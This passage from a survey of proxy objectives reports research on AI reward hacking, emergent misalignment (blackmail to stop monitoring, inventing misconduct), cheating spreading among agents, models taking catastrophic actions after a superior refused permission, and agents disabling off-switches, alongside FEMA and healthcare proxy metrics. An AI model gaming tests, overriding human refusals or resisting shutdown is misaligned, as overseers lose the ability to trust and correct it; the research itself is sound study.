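Developers publish some of their own figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model gamed 37.5% of a set of impossible programming problems, and 20% when the prompt discouraged it. The older Opus 4.6 gamed 45%, and 37.5% with the discouraging prompt. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8% with the discouraging prompt,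 while Opus 4.6's rose from 24% to 31.6%.

### Learning to game and other misbehaviour

A model that cheats on tests is a nuisance to programmers, but it would be more serious if learning to cheat also made the model worse in other ways. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reported broader misalignment in models that had learned from demonstrations of gaming on harmless tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues consider that work toy-like and unrealistic. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning on programming tasks with exploitable tests, which is closer to how developers train models. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny,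 2026), the models that learned the exploits went on to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety research.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. They gave it 103 programming problems with wrong tests and hinted at ways to cheat. Then they put it in situations unrelated to programming. In one, it could blackmail somebody to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it. In another, it worked for a trading firm that would expand its role if one more human manager broke the rules, and it could invent the offence. Misbehaviour in these situations rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in training runs where it never learned to.

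In some runs, Jose and Stastny added the statement "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" to the training instructions. The model still learned to cheat, but afterwards it behaved about as well elsewhere as a model that had never cheated. Anthropic's researchers had found the same, and call the technique inoculation prompting. A plausible explanation is that models already associate cheating with bad character, so rewarding forbidden cheating strengthens other bad traits too, whereas cheating with permission is just following instructions.

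Jose and Stastny tested whether a model could learn the permission as a belief instead. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to expose flaws. The model came to agree, defending the view in debate and approving of its own exploits. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than a model that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model. A model's stated views on cheating are evidently a poor predictor of how learning to cheat will change its behaviour.

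The benefit of the wording is also uncertain. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), found no measurable effect on the models it tested. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculation prompting and similar techniques can hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for poisonous fish dishes and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no harmful answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the trip was a fishing trip. With inoculation prompting, sentences that resembled the training instruction brought the misbehaviour back, even if they meant the opposite.

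Most of these models learned by imitating bad examples, such as insecure code and obvious lies, rather than from a reward. The effect was also weaker when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning, as developers' reinforcement learning usually does. The wording therefore seems worth using, but finding no problems on standard questions does not show that it worked.

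### Cheating among groups of agents

Those changes all took place in training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) shows that a model can also change its behaviour without training, because of what other agents do. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by a trick that the instructions forbade.

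When agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. In the first round, 33% cheated even though the record was still empty. The cause was one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when he removed it from the team instructions.

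Once the record showed that a teammate had cheated and the cheat had been accepted, 94% of those who saw it cheated too. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the commercial models, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid's explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. A test that changed only the label on the cheat supports this. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Most agents still copied the cheat, so the record must also encourage cheating by supplying a method that works. In a further experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one in the record, nearly always marked as rejected. Catching a cheat but leaving it in the record is therefore a weak remedy.

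Warnings from honest agents worked better, especially when given early. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But after the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid planted one permanent cheater in networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and nothing was labelled "accepted". The share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

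How long the habit lasts is less clear. Vaid gave some agents another problem with an empty record. Within one conversation, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat broke the rule again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The difference nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

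Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. The ranking of models is also unsettled. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Models in charge of catastrophes

*Nuclear Deployed!* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests what models do in four fictional scenarios where lives are at stake. In two, the model leads a country that is either seeking dominance through war or resisting an invasion. In the other two, it runs a laboratory that is either seeking international awards or fighting a pandemic with genetic technology. In each round, the model chooses from a short list of actions, exactly one of which is catastrophic (a nuclear strike in the war scenarios, human gene-editing in the laboratory ones). A second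 model, set to report bad news 75% of the time, describes what happens next. The researchers also made sure that the task could not fully succeed by harmless means.

The researchers ran each scenario 100 times with each of 12 models, for 4,800 runs of up to 30 rounds. Another 9,600 runs tested whether a model that had taken the catastrophic action would admit it, making 14,400 in all. Most of the models took the catastrophic action, at rates from 13% to 99%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did so in the war scenarios. Models were generally more likely to launch a strike when resisting an invasion than when seeking dominance. Among the ordinary models, those that scored better on reasoning tests were safer, but the specialised reasoning models of the time had unusually high rates.

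The basic rules gave the model full authority to act and let it ask a superior for permission if it was unsure. The superior always refused. Some models asked, then acted despite the refusal.

The prompt affected the results even more here than in the programming tests. Xu and colleagues required GPT-4o to get permission before acting and ran each scenario 1,000 times. Whether the superior refused or gave no clear answer, the model took the catastrophic action in at most ten runs of any scenario. An option to abandon the task also reduced the rate significantly, but by much less. Ten in a thousand would be a low rate in a programming test but intolerable for a nuclear arsenal, and the researchers rightly conclude that written restrictions are not enough.

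Unlike Node 1211, which gave human welfare no weight, these models gave it some. GPT-4o's rate of catastrophic action fell as the described casualties increased, and rose when the action seemed more likely to work or the news was worse. The importance of the task made no clear difference, which is odd for a decision-maker supposed to weigh a nation's survival against the harm its action would cause.

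The high rates need careful interpretation because the short list of actions left little room for a patient or inventive answer. Some governments reserve the option of a nuclear strike against an invasion, and gene-editing during a pandemic is a very different kind of act. The 12 models are several generations old, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones. The more durable finding is that the results depended heavily on whether the prompt gave the model authority to act alone, which the consortium in *Starfish* gave 1211.

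### Incoherent failures

Much of this evidence invites the conclusion that models fail by skilfully pursuing the wrong thing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, argue that capable models will more often fail by being inconsistent. They run a model many times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is the scatter around that average. The measure of incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. Suppose two models each fail half of their programming tests. One always passes the first test and fails the second, so its errors are all bias and its incoherence is 0%. The other passes each test in half of its runs. Its squared bias and variance are both 0.25, so its incoherence is 50%.

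Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and safety questions, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more scattered on the hardest. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

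Critics objected mainly to the word "incoherence". The LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The paper's measure would class this model as extremely incoherent, although it hardly ever goes wrong. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the experiments do not establish the paper's conclusion. In the discussion below the first post, the researchers agreed that they had overstated some implications and that the word was confusing, and they revised their blog post. But Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, defended the main idea, which is that if a model's bad behaviour is mostly variance, separate copies of it will not all push towards the same bad outcome.

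That defence is weaker when copies can see one another's work. In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, and 94% did after seeing an accepted cheat. If the rate were the same on every problem, variance would make up 93% of the error in the first case and only 6% in the second, because nearly all the agents cheated. High-variance failures can also be dangerous. For example, a model that launches a nuclear strike in ten runs out of a thousand has an incoherence of 99%.

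The most important limit, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, is that they chose tasks whose objectives they believed to be sound. They attribute bias to two sources: a model may depart from its training objective, or that objective may depart from what people intended. Node 1211's preference for simplicity is an example of the first, and the can-collecting robot's flat battery of the second. As models improve, they follow their training objective more closely, even when it is wrong, so variance and the first kind of bias shrink while the second remains. The result is therefore a reason not to expect a machine to develop a steady goal of its own, and it makes wrong objectives a larger share of the remaining concern.

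### From tests to real use

Nearly all of these rates measure how a model behaves when researchers deliberately tempt it. They do not show how often such temptations arise in ordinary work. Phan and colleagues warn that a low rate on their own benchmark may mean only that the agent ignored the particular opportunities they planted. Luo and colleagues' audit avoids this problem by using existing benchmarks, but these are still tests rather than ordinary work.

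A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models very rarely mention that they might be in a test, but the researchers could read only part of the models' reasoning, or none of it. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed such remarks in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model became more likely to misbehave in some cases. This suggests that models may behave better when they recognise a test, which would make test results too optimistic. But a model that thinks a task is a puzzle may cheat more freely than it would on real work. Phan and colleagues found no less cheating in runs where the agent said it suspected a test.

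Models being tested for hacking skills have also entered real systems that they believed were simulated. Anthropic examined four such cases involving its models in "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026). It judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment.

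## Proxy measures in real emergency and health decisions

Governments and hospitals have long used numerical stand-ins for human welfare to decide whom to protect or treat. The planners in *Starfish* count deaths through their casualty ceiling, but some official formulas leave deaths out.

### How FEMA values protection

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gives communities grants for projects that reduce future disaster damage, such as flood walls, storm shelters and raised houses. The law requires these projects to be cost-effective, and FEMA tests this by dividing a project's benefits by its costs. With few exceptions, a project needs a ratio of at least 1 to be eligible.

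Miller, Clancy and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Cost-Effectiveness*, a study that FEMA commissioned from the research organisation RAND, describe the calculation. The applicant estimates how much damage the project would prevent in disasters of different sizes, and how often each size occurs. FEMA's software turns this into an expected benefit per year, B. It then adds up the benefits over the project's useful life of T years, reducing later ones by a discount rate r:

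ratio = [B/(1 + r) + B/(1 + r)² + … + B/(1 + r)^T] / cost

The cost is the price of the project plus discounted maintenance. At a discount rate of 7%, a dollar of damage avoided 30 years from now counts for 13 cents. This rate works like a discount factor γ of about 0.93 per year in reinforcement learning.

Benefits include avoiding damage to buildings, interruptions to services, and the costs of temporary housing and emergency response. Wider economic growth and lower emissions do not count. Applicants may describe benefits that they can't express in money, but these don't change the benefit-cost ratio.

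FEMA's *Standard Economic Value Methodology Report* (2023) values an avoided death at $12.5 million. It values a minor injury at 0.3% of that, or $38,000, and a critical one, such as a severed spinal cord, at 59%, or about $7.4 million. An hour of anyone's time is valued at $40.23, the average hourly cost of employing someone in private industry. But FEMA's benefit-cost software applies the values for death and injury only to tornadoes, earthquakes and wildfires. A training handout, ARRO Consulting's *Benefit-Cost Analysis (BCA) and Technical Feasibility* (2026), still lists avoided deaths as a benefit only for certain hazards and types of project. The standard calculation for a flood wall therefore leaves out the drownings it would prevent.

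Where the software does count lives, it sometimes infers the number from another measure. To value a fire station, FEMA estimates how much more property would burn if engines had to come from the next station. It then multiplies that loss by 2.68, because fire deaths and injuries nationwide cost $2.68 for every dollar of property lost. For a station that serves 30,000 people and is five miles from the next one, this gives $1,143 a day in property and related losses, and $3,063 in deaths and injuries. To value an ambulance station, FEMA counts only deaths from cardiac arrest, because all the studies relating survival to response time are about cardiac arrest. Both methods make sensible use of the available data, but the second leaves out people a faster ambulance would save after a stroke or a crushed chest.

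Miller and colleagues report that the software also counts avoided mental stress and lost wages only if the benefit-cost ratio has already reached 0.75 without them. An older help page from California's emergency office, Cal OES's *How are mental health treatment costs and productivity losses calculated?*, justifies this on the grounds that FEMA's programmes are meant to reduce damage to property. The page lists values of $2,443 per person for treatment and $8,736 per earner for lost work, which add up to $27,244 for a family of four with two earners. If raising their house costs $100,000 and prevents $76,000 of damage, the project passes with a ratio of 1.03. If it prevents $74,000, the $27,244 is excluded and the project fails with a ratio of 0.74.

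### Two towns

This example uses invented numbers. Two towns each have 1,000 people in 400 houses, and each wants a flood wall that costs $8 million and lasts 30 years. Every year, each town has a 1% chance of a flood that would do damage equal to half the cost of rebuilding all its houses. Rebuilding a house costs $400,000 in the richer town and $160,000 in the poorer one.

The wall would prevent an average of $800,000 of damage a year in the richer town and $320,000 in the poorer one. At a 7% discount rate, thirty years of benefits are worth 12.4 times one year's benefit, so the benefit-cost ratios are 1.24 and 0.50. Only the richer town is eligible for a grant, although the walls would protect the same number of people.

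If the flood would also kill five people in either town, counting those deaths at $12.5 million each would add $625,000 a year to both sets of benefits. The poorer town's ratio would rise to 1.47, and both walls would pass. The theorems on omitted attributes concern a system that drives those attributes to their lowest possible level. Nobody is doing that here, but leaving out deaths still decides which town gets a wall.

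House prices matter less than this example might suggest. According to ARRO Consulting, FEMA's software uses the cost of replacing a building with a functionally equivalent one, not its market value. Two identical houses therefore count much the same, even if one is in a fashionable city and would sell for three times as much. Places with large, solidly built houses, or with many buildings close together, have the advantage.

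Some projects are easier to justify when property is cheap. When the RAND study appeared, FEMA assumed a standard benefit of $323,000 for buying out a house that floods, and a buyout that cost less than this passed without a full analysis. Buying out an expensive house needed more justification because its price was part of the cost.

It is uncertain whether the formula explains who gets the money. Miller and colleagues cite research showing that FEMA's disaster and mitigation funding goes disproportionately to wealthier, whiter communities. But they know of no evidence that clearly confirms or disproves two suspicions about the ratio: that some communities find it harder to reach 1, and that the paperwork discourages poorer ones from applying. States also choose which local projects to put forward, and rich towns can hire engineers to write better applications. McGee, in *A Place Worth Protecting*,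 is more critical and argues that awards based on property value neglect social vulnerability. The arithmetic supports that criticism for projects like the flood wall, but it can't show how much of the overall disparity the ratio causes.

FEMA does not rank projects by their benefit-cost ratios, so applicants gain nothing by scoring above 1. Miller and colleagues found that many applicants stop listing benefits soon after their ratio passes 1, although independent estimates put the average saving from such programmes at $4 to $6 per dollar spent. In the 2020 round of FEMA's main competitive programme, Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), the agency selected 22 of 568 competing projects. Their average ratio was 3.5, while the projects that reviewers never reached averaged 5.2. This very weak optimisation avoids the worst effects of maximising a bad score, since nobody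 searches for the project with the highest ratio, but it still excludes towns whose projects score below 1.

### Corrections and reversals

FEMA has tried several corrections. It lets applicants use national averages for some benefits, which helps places where the true figure is lower. It also began helping the most vulnerable communities with the analysis and awarding points for serving disadvantaged people when choosing among eligible projects. In 2024 FEMA cut the discount rate from 7% to 3.1% to make it easier for communities to show their projects were cost-effective.

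The most direct correction came in November 2024. FEMA's *Distributional Weights Methodology Report* (2024) starts from the idea that a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. It therefore multiplies the replacement value of a building by a weight that depends on the median household income of the surrounding area:

weight = (national median income / local median income)^1.4

The exponent, 1.4, represents how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. For an area with a median income of $53,611, when the national median was $75,149, the weight is 1.6, so a house that would cost $200,000 to replace counts as $320,000. FEMA set a minimum weight of 1, so that no rich area would lose by the change, and a maximum of 3.7. Without the maximum, the poorest area in the country would have had a weight of 112.

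Suppose the poorer town's median income is $40,000, which gives a weight of 2.4, and the richer town's is above the national median. The two flood walls then have the following ratios.

| Rule | Richer town | Poorer town |
|---|---|---|
| 7%, no weights | 1.24 | 0.50 |
| 3.1%, no weights | 1.93 | 0.77 |
| 7%, with weights | 1.24 | 1.19 |
| 3.1%, with weights | 1.93 | 1.86 |

The lower rate helps both towns but doesn't make the poorer one eligible, while the weights make the poorer town eligible at either rate. Some economists objected to such weights because they turn a test of efficiency into a means of redistribution. The weights also still apply to buildings, so if a landlord in another state owns the poorer town's houses, the landlord's property receives the weight and the tenants' lives still have no value in the flood calculation.

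On April 8, 2025, the White House budget office withdrew the guidance behind the lower rate and restored the 7% rate, according to FEMA's *Benefit-Cost Analysis*. FEMA (2025) applied the 7% rate to every project that had not yet received its award, so a project already under review could fail the benefit-cost test without any change in flood risk. FEMA had also cited the withdrawn guidance to support its income weights. Its notice about the discount rate does not mention the weights, and it is unclear whether they remained in effect.

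That month FEMA also announced it was ending BRIC, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)*. A federal court ordered the agency to restart the programme, and in March 2026 ASFPM's *BRIC Funding Alert* announced a new $1 billion round. The 7% rate still applies. The consultancy Tidal Basin (2026) advises applicants that projects now need "stronger, more immediate benefits" to pass.

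The rules for 2026 leave some room for judgement. For projects that cost less than $1 million, FEMA (2026) accepts a written account of the benefits, including life safety, and then estimates the ratio itself. This reduces the burden on small towns, but an official still has to turn the account into a number.

FEMA's *FY 26 Flood Mitigation Assistance Swift Current* (2026) sets the rules for a $600 million programme that pays to protect individual houses after a flood. A project can qualify through a benefit-cost analysis or, if it buys out or relocates a house, through expected savings to the national flood insurance fund. Only insured buildings are eligible, so a family that could not afford insurance gets nothing. FEMA may give higher priority to houses with a building value below $750,000, because this spreads the money over more properties. The number of properties is still a proxy for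 the number of people, but it is a closer one than the dollar value of damage.

FEMA had more freedom to revise its proxy than its staff believed. Officials told Miller and colleagues that they had been deferring to the budget office, but the researchers concluded that the law lets FEMA decide what "cost-effective" means. The agency could replace the ratio with a simpler test or count more kinds of benefit.

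### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Hospitals and insurers in the United States run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complicated needs. Many find those patients with an algorithm that predicts how much each patient's care will cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues, examined one such algorithm at a large academic hospital. The study compared the algorithm's risk scores with how ill the patients were, using records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients.

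At the score that led to automatic referral, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, a figure that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also reports.

The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The fault was in its target. Costs depend on how ill people are and how much care they get, and Black patients got less care for the same illnesses. For example, two patients might each need $10,000 of treatment, but obstacles might keep spending on one of them to $6,000. Even a perfect prediction of cost would rank that patient as less in need. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* calls this label bias, which occurs when developers train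 a model on a biased proxy instead of the ideal target.

This kind of failure differs from that of the boat that circled for points because the proxy did harm as soon as the hospital used it, without any search for a strange way to score well. More training on the same target would not have made the ranking fair.

The repair was fairly simple. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the algorithm's developer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84%. *Dissecting racial bias* is therefore good evidence that changing the target can work. It is weaker evidence about the size of the problem elsewhere because it covers one algorithm at one medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out. The bias checklist makes a stronger claim, linking cost-based predictions to disparities affecting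 tens of millions of patients. That is plausible because such predictions are common, but the disparity may not be as large everywhere.

Since then, medical societies have revised a number of clinical formulas. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* cites the American Thoracic Society, whose panel decided in 2023 that race should no longer be considered in interpreting lung tests. Removing race from such formulas addresses a different problem from that of the cost algorithm, which did not use race at all but had a biased target.

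A 2024 federal rule also required many hospitals and insurers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by such tools. But in the same year *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reported that there was no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether algorithms in use are biased. There can be a lot to check, as one insurer quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* uses algorithms in "almost every aspect" of its business.

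### Organ-failure scores

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals feared they would run out of ventilators. Many American plans for choosing among patients relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. It gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, and a higher total suggests a greater risk of death. The planners wanted to save as many lives as possible, so they used the score as a proxy for who would survive with treatment.

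The kidney points depend largely on the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood, so someone with long-standing kidney disease can have 3 points on an ordinary day. New York's 2015 guidelines put adults who scored above 11 in the group with the lowest priority for a ventilator. A patient with 9 points from a new illness and 3 from old kidney disease would fall into that group, but a patient with the same new illness and healthy kidneys would not. Kidney disease is more common among Black Americans, so the rule would disadvantage them more often.

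An academic organisation quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias* says that several studies found the score predicted death inaccurately for Black and white patients, in a pattern that would "divert resources away from Black patients". This means the score underestimated Black patients' chances of survival. Such studies mostly apply the score to past patients' records, so they show whom the rule would have disadvantaged, not how many people died because of it.

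The best defence of such scores is that the alternative may be worse. Without a rule, an exhausted doctor has to choose between two patients in a few minutes, perhaps without recording why. That doctor may share the biases built into the score and have others too. A written rule treats patients with the same results alike, and the public can debate it before the emergency. Researchers could find the problem with SOFA because the score was explicit enough to test against old records, and planners can correct it, for instance by ignoring points for long-standing kidney disease. These are strong reasons to have a written rule, but they do not justify keeping one that tests have shown to be unfair.

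The flood-wall ratio, the cost algorithm and the triage score all show that a badly chosen proxy can disadvantage people even without a powerful optimiser. The faults were not always noticed quickly, and FEMA's discount rate shows that a later government can reverse a correction. But people chose each of these proxies, could see what it measured and could change it.

### What AI does in emergency agencies

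In 2025 and 2026, emergency agencies were using AI mainly to supply information. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a machine-learned forecasting model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. The US National Hurricane Center consulted experimental predictions from Google DeepMind during the 2025 hurricane season. FEMA has used image recognition to find damaged buildings in aerial photographs, and analysts check the results. It has also tested a language model that helps local officials draft disaster plans. Some emergency call centres use AI to transcribe and translate calls or to handle non-urgent ones.

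None of these systems has authority like Node 1211's. Forecasters issue the warnings, officials order evacuations, and staff in FEMA's regional offices review applications for the Swift Current grants. Some other systems do act without waiting for a person. ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system on the US west coast, sends alerts within seconds, and some railways use them to slow trains automatically. Waiting for approval would make the alerts too late to be useful, and a false alarm usually causes only a short delay.

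A system that only advises can still affect who gets help. Doctors could recommend patients the cost algorithm had ranked lower, but its ranking largely determined whom the hospital considered. Damage mapping carries a similar risk. An aerial photograph shows a missing roof much more clearly than a flooded ground floor, so software that looks for visible damage may send inspectors to the wrong streets first. Analysts who check only the buildings the software flagged will not find the damaged ones it missed.

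## Attempts to specify objectives more safely, and their tests

An objective that leaves out human welfare can be changed to include it, but somebody has to decide whose welfare counts. For example, a flood planner scored on how fast it drains the streets could also lose points for every death. If the score leaves out people downstream in another country, the planner will still choose plans without counting their deaths.

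The best plan also depends on what the planner measures. If it can evacuate either 100 people with about ten years left to live or 30 children with about seventy, counting lives favours the first group by 100 to 30, while counting years of life favours the children by 2,100 to 1,000. The choice of discount rate matters too. If the planner discounts future deaths at 7% a year, the rate FEMA applies to future benefits, one death today counts as much as 7.6 deaths thirty years from now. At 3.1%, it counts as much as 2.5.

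The objective must also specify how much welfare counts relative to other goods. If the penalty for a death is too small, the planner will accept deaths to drain the streets slightly faster. If preventing deaths takes absolute priority, it can never reopen a road while doing so might kill one person. People disagree about all of this, and a planner that optimises hard will act on whatever weights it is given.

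Designers can patch an objective each time it fails. *MONA* (2025) calls this a reasonable strategy in most current cases, but notes that it works only if a fix can remove the problem without breaking the agent. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that do less damage when the objective is wrong.

### Penalties for side effects

Nobody can list everything a machine should leave alone. A side-effect penalty avoids the list by charging the agent for changing the world, whatever the change is. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

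task reward − β × deviation

The deviation is the distance between the current state of the world and some baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty for it. An agent crossing a room will walk around a vase because the detour reduces its reward only slightly, but an agent making an omelette will still break eggs because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

One simple measure of deviation is whether the agent could still return to the baseline. But this penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so the agent is penalised no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues instead propose relative reachability, which is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state. Ten vases, each whole or broken, have 1,024 possible states. Breaking one vase puts half of those states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5,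 and breaking all ten gives a penalty of 0.999. An agent that has already broken five, though, adds only 0.03 to its penalty by breaking the other five. Giving more weight to the states people value would help, but somebody would have to decide which states those are.

The choice of baseline causes different problems.

| Baseline | The agent's effects are measured against | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
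| Starting state | The world as it was at the start | Prevents changes made by other people |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Undoes its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | Misses delayed effects unless it looks ahead |

Krakovna and colleagues tested these baselines in tiny grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry person. With the starting-state baseline, an agent using relative reachability took the sushi off the belt because the person eating it would be irreversible. In another, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from the end of a belt, where it would break. With the inaction baseline, some agents took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back. Agents with no penalty usually behaved well in both worlds, so the penalties caused these mistakes. Relative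 reachability with the stepwise baseline avoided both mistakes, and also stopped the agent from pushing a box into a corner where it would be stuck.

The penalty that led the simulated agent to put the vase back on the belt would give a rescue planner a reason to return people to the flood. Inaction can also be a poor standard for judging an agent's effects. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash that spilled any coffee in the car, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling it while driving.

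*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures change by its effect on the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer generates a set of extra reward functions, which can be random. For each action, the agent estimates how well it could do on each extra reward after taking the action and after doing nothing. The penalty grows with the total difference. Breaking a factory's equipment interferes with many goals, probably including the designers' real goal. In small grid worlds, five random reward functions were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

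The simplest version failed a test in which the agent would be switched off after two steps unless it disabled an off-switch. Looking only one step ahead, the agent finds almost no difference between disabling the switch and doing nothing, because it is still running either way. If the extra goal is just to stay switched on, and the discount factor is 0.996 as in these experiments, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1. It would be 250 if the comparison were with being shut down. Turner and colleagues solve this by having the agent simulate several steps ahead.

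Some impact penalties apply to gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that escapes shutdown gains ability. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests with the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the off switch in some versions, which supports penalising both. But penalising every change also discourages improvements.

The most demanding of these tests used SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, rewarded agents for adding grey cells or removing red ones, but not for sparing the green patterns nearby. Their penalty used a single extra goal, which a network derived from random exploration. The table compares the penalised agent with an ordinary one.

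| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Add cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Add cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Add cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove cells | About 75% | Similar |

A cruder penalty for every cell that differed from the start prevented more damage in some of the static worlds. But in the world where cells appeared at random, the agent given this penalty wandered erratically and usually earned nothing.

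These results are encouraging because nobody told the agent that green cells mattered. But the researchers tested the agents on the same levels they had used for training, and a penalised agent can still do damage while it is learning. When the researchers made the penalty too strong, the agent stopped moving, which is safe in a game but would let people drown in a flood.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have studied the side effects of language-model agents mostly in tests, not in training. One test replaces the agent's real tools with a language model that imitates them, so that risky actions have no consequences. In the paper's own training experiments, none of the agents learned to ask which contact a user meant when the request was ambiguous.

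### Limiting the search

A designer can also leave the objective alone and limit how hard the system pursues it. A satisficer takes the first action that scores above a set threshold. A quantiliser starts with a group of actions that people trust as a whole, such as the plans that experienced emergency managers might draft. It ranks them by the objective and picks at random from the top few per cent.

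If one of 10,000 such plans is a disaster that happens to get the highest score, a system that maximises the score will choose it. A quantiliser that picks at random from the top 1% has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing it, and one that picks from the top 10% has a 1 in 1,000 chance. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. In general, picking from the top fraction q makes any plan at most 1/q times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random pick from the original collection, so the risk of disaster grows by at most the same factor.

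That guarantee depends on the collection. If 1% of the managers' plans were disasters and all of them scored well, the top 1% could consist entirely of disasters. Risk also grows with repeated decisions. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each time, a system that makes a thousand independent decisions has a 63% chance of at least one disaster. And it is hard to find a trusted collection of plans for an emergency nobody has faced before.

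*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, doubts that quantilisers are worth the loss of performance, because they plan less well in all cases, including the many where the objective is fine. That judgement is reasonable for a coding assistant but less convincing for a system that could kill thousands of people with one bad decision, where avoiding the worst plan may justify a moderate loss of performance.

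A narrower method reinforces each step only for its near-term results and an overseer's approval, not for later outcomes. The agent then has no incentive to learn a trick that brings reward many steps later. The DeepMind report cites experiments in which this prevented multi-step reward hacking by language-model agents, including in a task based on writing tests before code. However, the agent will also miss good long-term plans if the overseer does not recognise their value.

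### Treating the objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the situations they had in mind. The agent considers many possible true rewards and uses Bayes' rule to judge how probable each one is:

P(true | stated) ∝ P(stated | true) × P(true)

If the probable true rewards disagree strongly about some situation, the agent avoids it.

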